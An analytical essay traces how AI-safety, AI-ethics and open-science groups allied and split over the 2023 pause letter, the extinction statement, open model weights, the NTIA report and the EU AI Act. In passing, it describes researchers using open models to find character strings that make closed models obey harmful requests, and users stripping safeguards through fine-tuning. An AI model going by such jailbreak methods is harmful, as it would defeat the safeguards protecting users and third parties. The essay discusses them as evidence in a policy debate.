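The letter mentioned propaganda, job losses and watermarking, and it objected to leaving decisions to unelected technology leaders, so the charge that it addressed no present harms is a little too strong. But it left out data and working conditions, and the demand it printed in bold would have done nothing about either, because a six-month halt on larger models would have left GPT-4 in use and its moderators in the same jobs.

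Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported similar objections from two of the researchers whose work the letter cited. Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, said that the letter asserted "a set of priorities" that benefited the Institute's supporters, and that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had co-written a paper arguing that present-day AI could worsen existential risks, for example by influencing decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She said AI could do that without reaching human-level intelligence. She worried about both existential risk and present systems, so the two-camp picture fits her poorly.

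Tegmark answered that both short-term and long-term risks deserved serious attention, and that citing someone meant only that they endorsed the sentence in question. That rule is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection to citing "Stochastic Parrots". The sentence that cited the paper was about systems with "human-competitive intelligence", a description its authors objected to. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whose work was also cited, stood by the letter's contents.

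In its published answers, the Institute "absolutely" denied neglecting present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and concentrated economic power as serious problems and mentioned its support for the EU's AI Act, on which it and others later campaigned in Brussels. It told people who thought human-level AI was hype that they could be right, but that existing systems were dangerous enough anyway.

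None of the four "Stochastic Parrots" authors had signed the letter, so their statement was a refusal to join, not a break. Reuters' word "disown" suggests an earlier alliance, but Gebru had criticised the money and ideas behind such groups in print the year before. The two sides did support some of the same policies, and Vardi signed although he disliked nearly the whole text. The four would not do the same because they believed the story told in the letter was itself harmful, and signing would have spread it in return for a few recommendations.

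The Institute opened the letter with its reasons, one of which was a description of AI that its critics had spent years disputing. Those critics might have been more likely to support an agreement that left the reasons out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign for the opposite reason. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) said that six months would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it". He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and he expected the first serious mistake to kill everyone. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wanted international agreements to set a falling limit on the computing power anyone could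 use for training, and he wanted states to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

Yudkowsky also refused to sign the letter, but in a friendlier way, and he explained openly in his essay how far his own demand went beyond it. Groups that agree on the danger can still disagree about how much to ask for, and the choice between a six-month pause and a permanent one is a policy core question. The same disagreement returned when people called for a slowdown again in 2025 and 2026.

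Other critics doubted the signatories' motives. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, published soon after the letter, accepts that the letter identified real risks, including job losses and loss of control. It objects that the threshold matched OpenAI's best product exactly, so a pause would hold OpenAI back while rivals improved their own models. Many of those rivals employed people who had signed.

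This suspicion had some basis. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018 on poor terms, and PC Gamer reported that his foundation gave the Institute about 3.5 million euros in 2021, making the foundation its largest listed donor. Tegmark called the accusation "hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

The match between the threshold and GPT-4 proves little about motive, since any pause on the most advanced models restricts the leading company first. The Institute also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, in which case it was probably too short for other companies too. Some signatories did stand to gain, as critics said, but that is no evidence about the motives of people such as Winfield or Vardi, who had no laboratory to protect. The Center for Data Innovation, an industry-backed group whose backers included Google, raised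 a different objection, warning that a pause would let China gain an advantage.

### Signatories who kept building

No major laboratory paused. Fortune (2023) reported the day after the letter came out that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. But some signatories worked for AI companies or ran them, and in their case it is harder to distinguish refusing the pause from breaking with the alliance.

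Engineers at Meta and Google who signed the letter did not commit their employers, so they broke no promise when those companies kept training models. Mostaque ran Stability AI, but the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so he could sign without giving up anything his company was selling. The high threshold let smaller firms support a limit on their largest competitors, which made the letter easier to sign and their signatures weaker evidence of commitment.

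Musk told an audience in Paris on 16 June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to state his view for the record, Fortune reported. In July, Fortune also reported, he launched a new AI company, xAI. The six-month pause he had asked existing companies to observe would have lasted until late September if it had begun on the letter's date, so he announced a new competitor within that period.

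In fairness to him, the signatories asked for a joint pause that included every key developer, and nobody had agreed to one. A person can support a joint pause and keep working until others agree to it, just as a government can want arms control and buy weapons until a treaty is ready. The Institute itself said that laboratories might like a pause but feel competitive pressure to go on. Launching a company in July also did not mean that it was already training anything more powerful than GPT-4.

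The defence explains Musk's choice, but the choice wasn't neutral, because he added another competitor to what the letter called an "out-of-control race". He also can't rely on the distinction between an individual's signature and an employer's policy, since he founded the company. Launching xAI counts as a break because it publicly undercut the alliance's aim, although he never renounced the letter and the pause had already failed by then. The launch hurt the alliance's reputation more than its prospects, because it gave the critics who had suspected a commercial motive their best example.

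The episode fits the ACF hypothesis that groups with economic interests change position more freely than groups that exist for a cause. But it is one case, and an unusually rich and erratic person does not represent companies well. The non-profit organisers did not reverse themselves. In September Tegmark was asking for an agency that would have to approve AI systems before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, along with oversight of large computing clusters and clearer liability law. He had gone from asking for a short halt to asking for permanent rules, which signatories such as Perilli might not have supported.

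### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside such risks as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 people working in AI had signed it. The organisers confirmed each signatory by email or in person, evidently because of the false names on the pause letter in March.

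The extinction statement's signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies the pause letter had tried to stop. Microsoft executives also signed, but Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Bengio, Russell, Barto and Mostaque supported both documents. Other signatories of the statement included Geoffrey Hinton, who like Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; the climate campaigner Bill McKibben; and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a scholar who has studied relations between the AI safety and ethics communities.

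The Institute's pause letter gave many reasons for one demand, which kept out the companies that would have had to pause. The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement gave a single reason and demanded nothing. Somebody worried only about discrimination could no longer sign in good conscience, but the head of a laboratory could sign and still approve a larger training run.

Its organisers kept it brief for a sensible reason. They wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared it. Common knowledge means that each person knows of the others' concern and knows that the others know too. A scientist who privately fears extinction but expects ridicule from colleagues may keep quiet, and a list with Hinton and Bengio near the top removes much of the embarrassment. Detailed proposals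 would have given potential signatories something to object to, and fewer would have signed.

The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A company that calls its technology potentially deadly also implies that the technology is very powerful, and a chief executive who raises the alarm may hope to help governments write the rules. But laboratory leaders had acknowledged such risks before, and some of the signatories had nothing to sell. Since signing carried no obligations, both sincere and cynical chief executives would have signed, so the signatures can't settle the question.

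The sentence leaves out almost everything a legislator would need. It doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, how likely or how soon this is, or who should prevent it. It doesn't mention licences, compute thresholds, open weights or whether companies should keep building larger models. Signatories could agree that the risk of extinction from AI is a global priority and still disagree about policy, just as people who consider pandemics a global priority can disagree about whether to restrict research on dangerous viruses or fund more of it.

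The extinction statement also omits present harms. In the press release, Hendrycks listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks to deal with alongside extinction, but the signatories had signed only the statement. The statement offered less than the pause letter to the critics who had rejected that letter in March, because it dropped the watermarks, audits and liability rules on which they and the Institute partly agreed.

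The extinction statement's organisers wanted to "open up discussion" and did not present it as a policy, so it is not quite the vague agreement that Stix and Maas had feared. But the partners could not tell from it where they disagreed.

The extinction statement can't show whether an alliance held, because its signatories achieved their shared aim, expressing concern in public, on the day it was published. After that, a signatory could contradict it only by declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI was not a priority. Training a more powerful model was consistent with the statement, because a developer could argue that careful companies should reach the frontier before reckless ones. Signatories could also ask for strict licences or oppose them as the wrong way to reduce the risk.

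Rawls's test gives no result either, because the extinction statement had no terms for a stronger party to keep or drop. The pause letter was vague, but it specified an action, the companies that should take it and a minimum period, so by the autumn anyone could see that the companies had not complied. When some of the laboratories whose leaders had signed the extinction statement opposed a Californian safety bill in 2024, critics could call them hypocrites, but the statement's 22 words didn't commit the companies to supporting any particular measure.

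## The dispute over open model weights, 2023 to 2024

Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement dealt with open weights. Over the next year and a half, catastrophic-risk groups and open-science advocates disagreed over whether developers should publish their models' weights, although both distrusted the largest AI companies and wanted outsiders to be able to examine those companies' systems.

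### What the two sides shared

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest case against releasing some future foundation models, which are general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, that people can adapt to many tasks. Elizabeth Seger and many of her co-authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced systems. They still saw "very good reasons" to spread influence over AI beyond the major laboratories, and suggested doing so through citizens' assemblies and elected oversight boards.

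The main reply was *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Its 25 authors worked at universities, at non-profits, and at companies that publish or host open models, including Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face. Two of them, Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI and Peter Cihon of GitHub, had earlier commented on Seger's paper. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of Seger's co-authors, had argued in 2019 against splitting the AI debate into two camps. The people who led this dispute knew one another's arguments well, so little of it came from misunderstanding.

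Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, who signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, belonged to both groups. His company had published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022. Seger and colleagues quote him explaining that decision as a refusal to leave "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". The pause letter contained much the same complaint about unelected technology leaders.

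Mostaque also told the BBC that he feared people might lose control of systems more capable than themselves, Fortune (2023) reported that May. Fortune noted that his company was meanwhile racing ahead with new products. His fear can conflict with his support for open weights, because publishing a model that nobody can control gives it to everybody. Stability AI made nothing close to such a model in 2023, so Mostaque didn't yet have to choose. He resigned in 2024, saying he wanted to fix the concentration of power in AI. In NYU Tandon's *Stability AI CEO steps down ‘to fix concentration of power in AI’*, the computer scientist Chinmay Hegde suggested that Mostaque's real target might be closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT.

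Yoshua Bengio signed the pause letter too, and had to explain why he had signed alongside people whose politics he opposed. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he answered that the letter was about one specific subject and that signing it did not bind him to anything else its signatories had said. He distanced himself from much of what longtermists had written, and asked why computing should escape the kind of regulation that governments apply to drugs, cars and aircraft. Members of his research institute, Mila in Montreal, later took both sides in the dispute over open weights. Alan Chan co-wrote Seger's paper, while Irina Rish and Blake Richards signed a statement in favour of openness.

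### Meta's releases and the protest against them

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models. Researchers could apply for the weights and had to accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later somebody leaked the weights, and anyone could then download them. In June two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to express concern about how the company had handled the release.

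Meta responded by opening up further, releasing Llama 2 on 18 July under a licence that, unlike the first Llama's, allowed commercial use. Robison (2023) pointed out in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* that companies with more than 700 million monthly users could not use the model commercially under the standard licence, and that nobody could use its output to train other large language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, objected that Meta was misusing the term "open source".

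On 29 September protesters gathered outside Meta's offices in San Francisco. In their announcement, which appears in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), they demanded that the company stop publishing model weights, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation". The organiser, Holly Elmore, said that, unlike Meta, other leading laboratories did not plan to keep releasing their weights.

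Some people who shared Elmore's fears had objected beforehand to the claim that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe". They thought the Llama models of 2023 were far from dangerous on the scale that worried them, and that a false alarm would make people less likely to believe a true one later. They would have preferred a protest against Meta's policy of releasing whatever it built next. Elmore's side replied that the models were already unsafe and later ones would be worse. Another early complaint, that Meta's models were not really open source, disappeared from most of the protest's material because it implied that Meta should release more.

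Supporters of openness responded to the protest by arguing that people could trust AI only if developers built it in the open, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that beSpacific reposted as *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*.

### The open-science side organises

Open-science advocates had begun to organise before the protest, in response to the EU's draft AI Act. On 26 July 2023 six organisations published a joint paper for EU lawmakers, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They were EleutherAI, Hugging Face (which hosts AI models), GitHub (which hosts software code), Creative Commons, the data and research group LAION, and the policy group Open Future. According to Open Future, they acted because the European Parliament had added rules for foundation models to the draft law.

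GitHub feared that the EU would regulate people who share unfinished components as if they were selling a product. Its own announcement, GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, warned that this would hurt individual developers and non-profit researchers. The six groups therefore made five requests:

1. Define the components of an AI system clearly.
2. Make clear that people who develop components together and put them in public repositories don't thereby take on the Act's obligations.
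3. Have the planned AI Office, an EU body, coordinate with open-source developers.
4. Let researchers carry out limited tests in real-world conditions.
5. Set proportionate requirements for foundation models, and take account of the different ways in which people develop and release them.

These were mostly secondary matters in the ACF's sense, and the six groups accepted the principle of the law. They wrote that openness alone could not guarantee good outcomes and that AI needed standards, oversight and clear liability. A catastrophic-risk group could have agreed with them on that point. The final Act exempts providers of open general-purpose models from some duties, unless a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, as Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains.

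Their best example of outside scrutiny was Lensa, an app that turned people's photographs into glamorous illustrations. A reporter found that it produced sexualised images of women. Lensa ran on Stable Diffusion, whose training data came from a public dataset that LAION compiled, so the reporter could search the dataset and find images that encouraged the behaviour. No outsider could have traced the cause this way for a model with secret training data.

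But the example supports open data more than open weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 without its training data, so a reporter with the same suspicion about that model could not have checked it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that weights make some kinds of transparency possible but reveal nothing about data sources, working conditions or energy use.

In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, a much larger group signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The statement has 1,821 signatures. Its signatories accepted that criminals could abuse open models, but argued that the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

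Seger and colleagues proposed several arrangements between full release and full secrecy, and they wanted public authorities to supervise the companies. They did not hold the view that the signatories attacked. The phrase fits a caricature of the catastrophic-risk position better than it fits their paper, as one would expect if each side was already exaggerating the other's aims.

The signatories of Mozilla's statement were also a narrow alliance. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, Deborah Raji, Abeba Birhane and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute were all known for criticising the harm that companies do with AI. They signed beside Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, three people from the French company Mistral AI, an investor from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and France's minister for digital affairs. The signatories acknowledged "different views on how open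 source AI should be managed and released". They asked for investment in a range of approaches, from open source to open science, but did not say whether a developer should ever withhold a model. Like the extinction statement, the text was general enough for people with very different interests to sign.

### The case for withholding some models

The argument of Seger and colleagues has five premises:

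1. Some future models will be able to cause extreme harm, meaning serious physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society.
2. Nobody can undo a release.
3. Users can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights they hold.
4. Publishing a highly capable model is likely to help attackers more than defenders.
5. Developers can provide many of the benefits of openness by less risky means.

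From these premises they concluded that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, at least at first, and that governments should enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough. They said they did not consider existing models too risky and that open release had so far done much more good than harm. They added that a model might become safe to publish later, once society had better defences.

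The argument depends on its first premise, for which Seger and colleagues offered early signs but no demonstration. They reported that GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful chemicals in pre-release testing, and that Anthropic, after testing its own model with biosecurity experts, expected serious effects within two or three years. Both findings came from the companies' own tests, and the companies described the present danger as small or incomplete. Seger and colleagues argued that it was still prudent to assume the next generation might be dangerous, because capabilities often come as a surprise and developers sometimes discover them only after release.

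Almost nobody disputed that releasing a model's weights is irreversible, and Kapoor and colleagues agreed that it is. A developer that later finds a flaw also can't make anyone install a corrected version. Users of ordinary software usually want security updates, which protect them, but a safety update to a model may remove something its users enjoy, such as the ability to generate nude art, so they have a reason to keep the old version.

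There is good evidence that safeguards are easy to remove. Users disabled the filter that Stability AI built into Stable Diffusion to block sexual images, and in later versions the company removed inappropriate images from the training data instead. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune a model (retrain it on new examples) without company oversight. Such a person doesn't need much money. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model, while running it cost between 0.2 and 6 cents per 750-word request.

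Open weights can also make closed models easier to attack. Researchers used open models, including Llama 2, to find strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4 and on Google's and Anthropic's models. Seger and colleagues described this as another drawback of releasing weights. An open-science advocate could reply that the attack showed how poorly protected the closed models were, and that their developers would not have learned of the weakness so soon without open models to study.

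The fourth premise reverses a familiar argument about software. When programmers publish their code, attackers can find its flaws, but defenders can find them too and fix them quickly, so publication tends to favour defence. Seger and colleagues relied on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who asked when publication favours attackers. The answer depends on five things:

- how likely attackers and defenders are to obtain the knowledge anyway
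- how well each can use it
- how many more people will work on defences once it is public
- whether an effective fix exists
- how hard it is to spread the fix to everyone who needs it.

AI models do badly on the last two because researchers often can't find the cause of a model's bad behaviour, and nobody can update copies on other people's machines. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative and expected the balance to differ between models.

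Open-science advocates had the most practical reason to doubt the claim about alternatives. Seger and colleagues suggested that developers could release a model in stages, pay outsiders who report dangerous behaviour, give auditors special access, or let vetted researchers download the weights. But researchers would then need the company's permission. Seger and colleagues acknowledged this and warned of "independence by permissions", where academics do honest work but the company determines what they can study. They suggested that a neutral body decide who gets access.

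LLaMA was available only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked it within a week. Seger and colleagues wrote that leaks would be frequent because the files are small and easy to share. They proposed that laboratories check who is requesting a model, keep records and mark each copy so that they can trace it. These measures might deter a careless researcher, but they would not undo a leak.

### Marginal risk

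Kapoor and colleagues didn't deny that criminals can misuse open models, but they asked how much harm these models add beyond what people can already cause with a search engine, ordinary software or a closed model. They called this added harm marginal risk. For example, an open model that explains how a virus spreads adds no marginal risk if an encyclopedia contains the same explanation.

They proposed six steps for assessing it, and tried them out on the use of AI to find weaknesses in software:

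1. Identify the threat and who might carry it out. In this case attackers, from lone hackers to state-backed teams, use a model to find flaws that they can exploit.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automated tools for this purpose, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw while a defender must deal with all of them.
3. Assess the existing defences. Defenders run similar tools on their own systems, protect them in several layers and reward people who report flaws.
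4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded with an open model. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably spot misuse, because looking for flaws is a normal part of security work.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can use the same models, and they know their own systems better than attackers do.
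6. State the assumptions. The assessment holds if defenders keep their lead in access to the best tools, invest in using them, and find that better models don't greatly change the balance.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time, but they judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Image-editing software had long made such pictures possible, but open models let people without any skill make them of a particular person, and the developers' guardrails were easy to get round. The models run on ordinary laptops, so governments can't realistically stop people from having them. Kapoor and colleagues considered plausible defences hard but thought that action against the distribution of specially adapted models, and of the images themselves, was feasible and warranted.

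This result is awkward for both sides. It shows that the framework can count against open release. But the harm it confirmed was already occurring and was the kind AI ethics groups had long worried about, while evidence on the dangers that most troubled catastrophic-risk groups remained thin.

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. One was Seger's paper, which they assessed only on cyberattacks. They wrote that it described creating malicious software in broad terms without saying who would do it, did not establish how serious such attacks already were, and offered no evidence that open models had contributed to any. They added that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong, but could not by itself demonstrate added risk.

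The criticism is fair, but it weakens Seger's argument less than it seems to. Seger and colleagues made a conditional claim about models that did not yet exist, which no record of past incidents could confirm. Kapoor and colleagues assessed the evidence available in early 2024. A reader could accept both papers, support releasing every model that existed then, and still expect to oppose releasing a later one.

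The framework also leaves out some of what catastrophic-risk groups feared. In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues set aside scenarios in which AI systems take control, calling them speculative. They acknowledged that their method can't detect dangers nobody has thought of, and that it doesn't weigh benefits against risks, so a developer can't use it alone to decide whether to release a model. Mozilla was more skeptical about unknown dangers. In March 2024 it and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, wrote to the US Department of Commerce to urge great caution about regulating open models. Mozilla (2024) announced that its own longer submission would dispute warnings about "unknown unknowns", which it counted among the arguments for restricting access.

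### Facts, burdens of proof and power

Kapoor and colleagues attributed the controversy to poor evidence, conceptual confusion and "fundamental philosophical disagreements". They hoped to reduce the first two but thought some of the philosophical tensions would probably never go away, especially those linked to the interests of the people involved.

Much of the dispute was about facts: whether models give attackers more help than the internet does, whether closed models' safeguards work, and whether defenders gain as much as attackers from a release. Experiments can at least partly settle such questions for a given model. Two early studies that Kapoor and colleagues cited found that language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. A later study of a better model might find the opposite, and both sides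 said they would take such a study into account.

Experiments cannot settle what to do while the risks remain uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues wanted policymakers to consider restrictions once researchers had reduced the uncertainty and shown the added risk to be significant. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess a highly capable model before publishing it, and to look for other ways of sharing it if the risks outweighed the benefits. Each side put the burden of proof on the other, and each had reasonable grounds. Evidence of harm from a published model arrives after the release, when nobody can withdraw the model. But if developers must always prove a model safe, they may never publish anything useful, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose tool has no harmful use.

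They also disagreed about who should hold power. Kapoor and colleagues listed first among the benefits of openness that it spreads the power to decide how a model may behave. The developer of a closed model decides alone what it will discuss, and everyone who builds on the model inherits that decision. With an open model, a hospital, a school or a government can set different rules. Seger and colleagues did not dispute this, but they distinguished four things that people mean by "democratising" AI: widening its development, widening its use, sharing its profits and giving the public control over it. Publishing a model helps most with the first, somewhat with the second and third, and least with the fourth, because people who can't program gain no say in how AI affects society when a company like Meta releases a model.

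They also doubted that open release weakens the largest companies as much as its supporters hoped. When outside programmers improve Meta's model, Meta can build the improvements into its own products and hire the programmers, who already know its tools. Kapoor and colleagues partly agreed. They expected open models to increase competition among applications but not among the few suppliers of specialised chips.

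Both groups objected to concentrated corporate power but proposed different remedies. Open-science advocates wanted to distribute the models, while Seger and colleagues wanted democratic governments to supervise the companies that own them. This disagreement was about the policy core, so their shared complaint was enough for them to sign some of the same statements but not to agree on a policy.

Stix and Maas had hoped the near-term and long-term camps would agree on publication norms, among other subjects. Open weights were the most important publication question in the three years after their paper, and the camps did not agree on it. Open-science advocates, who were professionally committed to publishing, were a third party, and several prominent AI ethics scholars sided with them.

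Only part of this rift was the breakup of an alliance, because most open-science advocates had never campaigned with catastrophic-risk groups. Mostaque had signed the pause letter, but the models he published were below its threshold and so consistent with it. Signatories like him had supported caution at the frontier, but they disagreed with the restrictions that others proposed next, which would in time have reached their own work.

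### The NTIA report

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that asked the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) handled the report. It asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

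The marginal-risk framework spread quickly in those months. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarised all six steps for a policy audience. The NTIA adopted the same approach. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that the agency considered the risks specific to open weights, not those of AI in general.

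The agency published its conclusions on 30 July. It recommended that the government actively monitor for risks but not restrict the weights of systems then available (NTIA, 2024). It supported open weights because small companies, researchers and non-profits could build on them.

Open-science advocates had got the outcome they wanted, largely by the method they had proposed, but the NTIA based its report more on uncertainty than on confidence that open models were safe. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes passages in which the agency wrote that nobody could easily predict future capabilities from current evidence, and that even with a perfect prediction it would be "extremely difficult" to quantify the added risks and benefits. The agency also admitted it had "relatively little insight" into future models. It advised the government to collect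 evidence and decide in advance which actions would suit which risks.

Catastrophic-risk groups could accept much of this, because Seger and colleagues hadn't asked anyone to restrict existing models. The two sides disagreed about what to do with a model that might be dangerous when nobody could yet prove it, and the NTIA put off that question. By then, the groups' allies and opponents were arguing about it in California, where open-source developers objected that a safety bill would hold them responsible for what other people did with their models.

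### Whether positions moved after 2024

Meta still supported open models at the end of 2024. Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, told a conference that December that AI would progress in the coming decades only "if we go the open route", as Fortune (2024) reported. In 2025, companies that had hardly figured in the American debate, or had been seen as favoring closed models, released open models.

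In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, published the weights of R1, a model that could compete with leading American systems on difficult reasoning problems. Seger and colleagues had addressed their recommendations to developers and governments in general, but an American rule would not have stopped DeepSeek from publishing R1. In August OpenAI, which had kept its main language models closed since it released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, published two open-weight models.

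These releases strengthened part of each argument. Once a capable Chinese model is available to everyone, an American company adds little risk by publishing a similar one, so the marginal-risk test allows it. But if people apply the test to each release separately, every new model can pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last one published, while the total risk grows. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for other baselines, including a comparison with restricted access to the same model, which would catch this problem. Seger's approach would also catch it, since it considers everything a model can do and not only what it adds, but it works only if nearly every capable developer follows it.

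Seger and colleagues reported that a model equal to GPT-3, which had cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, would have cost about $450,000 by September 2022. If prices keep falling like that, withholding a model only delays its spread. A delay is still valuable if people use it to prepare, which is why Seger and colleagues wrote "at least not initially". The shorter the gap between closed models and their open equivalents, the less time withholding a model gives people to build defences.

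Some of those concerned about catastrophic risk moved towards accepting that open models would exist and managing them. In a September 2025 paper listed on his FAR.AI profile page, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors identified 16 technical problems with managing the risks of open-weight models, from training data to monitoring after release. They wrote that these models offer advantages as well as risks, and that the science of making them safe requires open research methods and evaluations as well as open weights. Open-science advocates had been asking for that kind of openness since 2023.

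In April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown strong abilities in cybersecurity, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that private actors could not be left in sole charge of such high-stakes decisions and that a government agency should oversee them. He also wanted an agreement with China. Kapoor and colleagues had flagged that their cybersecurity example assumed better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By April 2026, that assumption was much harder to rely on than it had been in 2024.

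Companies remained divided over open models. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, described a 2026 open letter that supported them and defended distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. Anthropic did not sign the letter and published its own position three days later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed the danger that authoritarian governments might build models more powerful than American ones. In 2023 the argument had mostly been about what criminals or terrorists could do with a published model, whereas Anthropic was now arguing about which countries would lead in AI.

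## Foundation models in the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The open-source organisations that lobbied the EU in July 2023 were reacting to rules for foundation models, which EU documents mostly call general-purpose AI. AI ethics groups and catastrophic-risk groups had demanded these rules together for more than a year. France, Germany and Italy later tried to replace the rules with self-regulation, but the final AI Act kept them.

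### How the models entered the text

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal would have regulated AI mainly by its use. Software that screens job applicants, for example, would have counted as high-risk, and whoever put it on the market would have had to document it, test it and manage its risks. A language model that can screen applicants, write poems and do much else has no fixed use, so its developer would have had almost no duties.

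Under this approach, a small company that built a hiring tool on OpenAI's GPT-3 would have been responsible for any bias in the tool, even though only OpenAI could examine the data that the bias came from.

The European Parliament and the Council then amend what the Commission proposes. Voters elect the Parliament's members (MEPs). In the Council, ministers from the national governments negotiate under a presidency that passes to a new country every six months. Slovenia, which held the presidency in late 2021, added an article on general-purpose AI to the Council's draft. France took over in January 2022 and considered moving the article to a more prominent place, according to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022).

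The Institute argued for much stronger duties in that paper, published in May 2022. It wanted developers of general-purpose systems to meet the Act's standards for accuracy and cybersecurity, assess foreseeable misuse, check regularly for new risks and register their systems in an EU database. An outside body would check their compliance before a system went on sale.

The paper does not mention extinction. Its main example of harm is a language model with an anti-Muslim bias, which could carry over into news articles, teaching materials and chatbots built on the same model. It also borrows an economic argument from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI: if the law ignored the developers, who were nearly all American or Chinese, the burden of compliance would fall on small European firms.

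### A joint campaign

These arguments suited civil-liberties groups too. In June 2022 Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute co-wrote an article, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022). They said that the original proposal had endangered both "fundamental rights and safety", using each camp's usual term.

That October ten organisations sent MEPs a letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society signed it alongside European Digital Rights, Access Now, the Irish Council and other rights groups. They asked that developers of general-purpose AI meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, and that companies using the models be responsible for what they controlled, such as human oversight. They listed harms the models had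 already caused, including encouraging self-harm and revealing personal data.

The Council agreed its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It accepted duties for developers but left the Commission to define them later. It also let developers avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in the system's instructions, unless they had reason to expect misuse.

The broadest joint effort came in April 2023. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies corporate power in AI, Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of DAIR, and four colleagues published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023). They made five points:

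1. The definition should cover many kinds of technology, including models much less glamorous than chatbots.
2. General-purpose models carry risks of their own, which the companies that build on them can't remove.
3. The law should cover the whole life of a model, including how developers collect the data.
4. A legal disclaimer should not release a developer from responsibility.
5. Lawmakers should not write narrow tests into the law while researchers still disagree about how to evaluate models.

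Fifty-seven people and institutions signed the brief, according to the Mozilla Foundation, which had helped write it. One was Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who published the extinction statement the following month. Others worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two institutes concerned with extreme risks. Gebru and Hendrycks had taken opposite sides on the pause letter, which she attacked on 31 March, but within weeks they were on the same side on a European law. Sayash Kapoor and Noemi Dreksler also signed the brief, and later wrote opposing papers on open weights.

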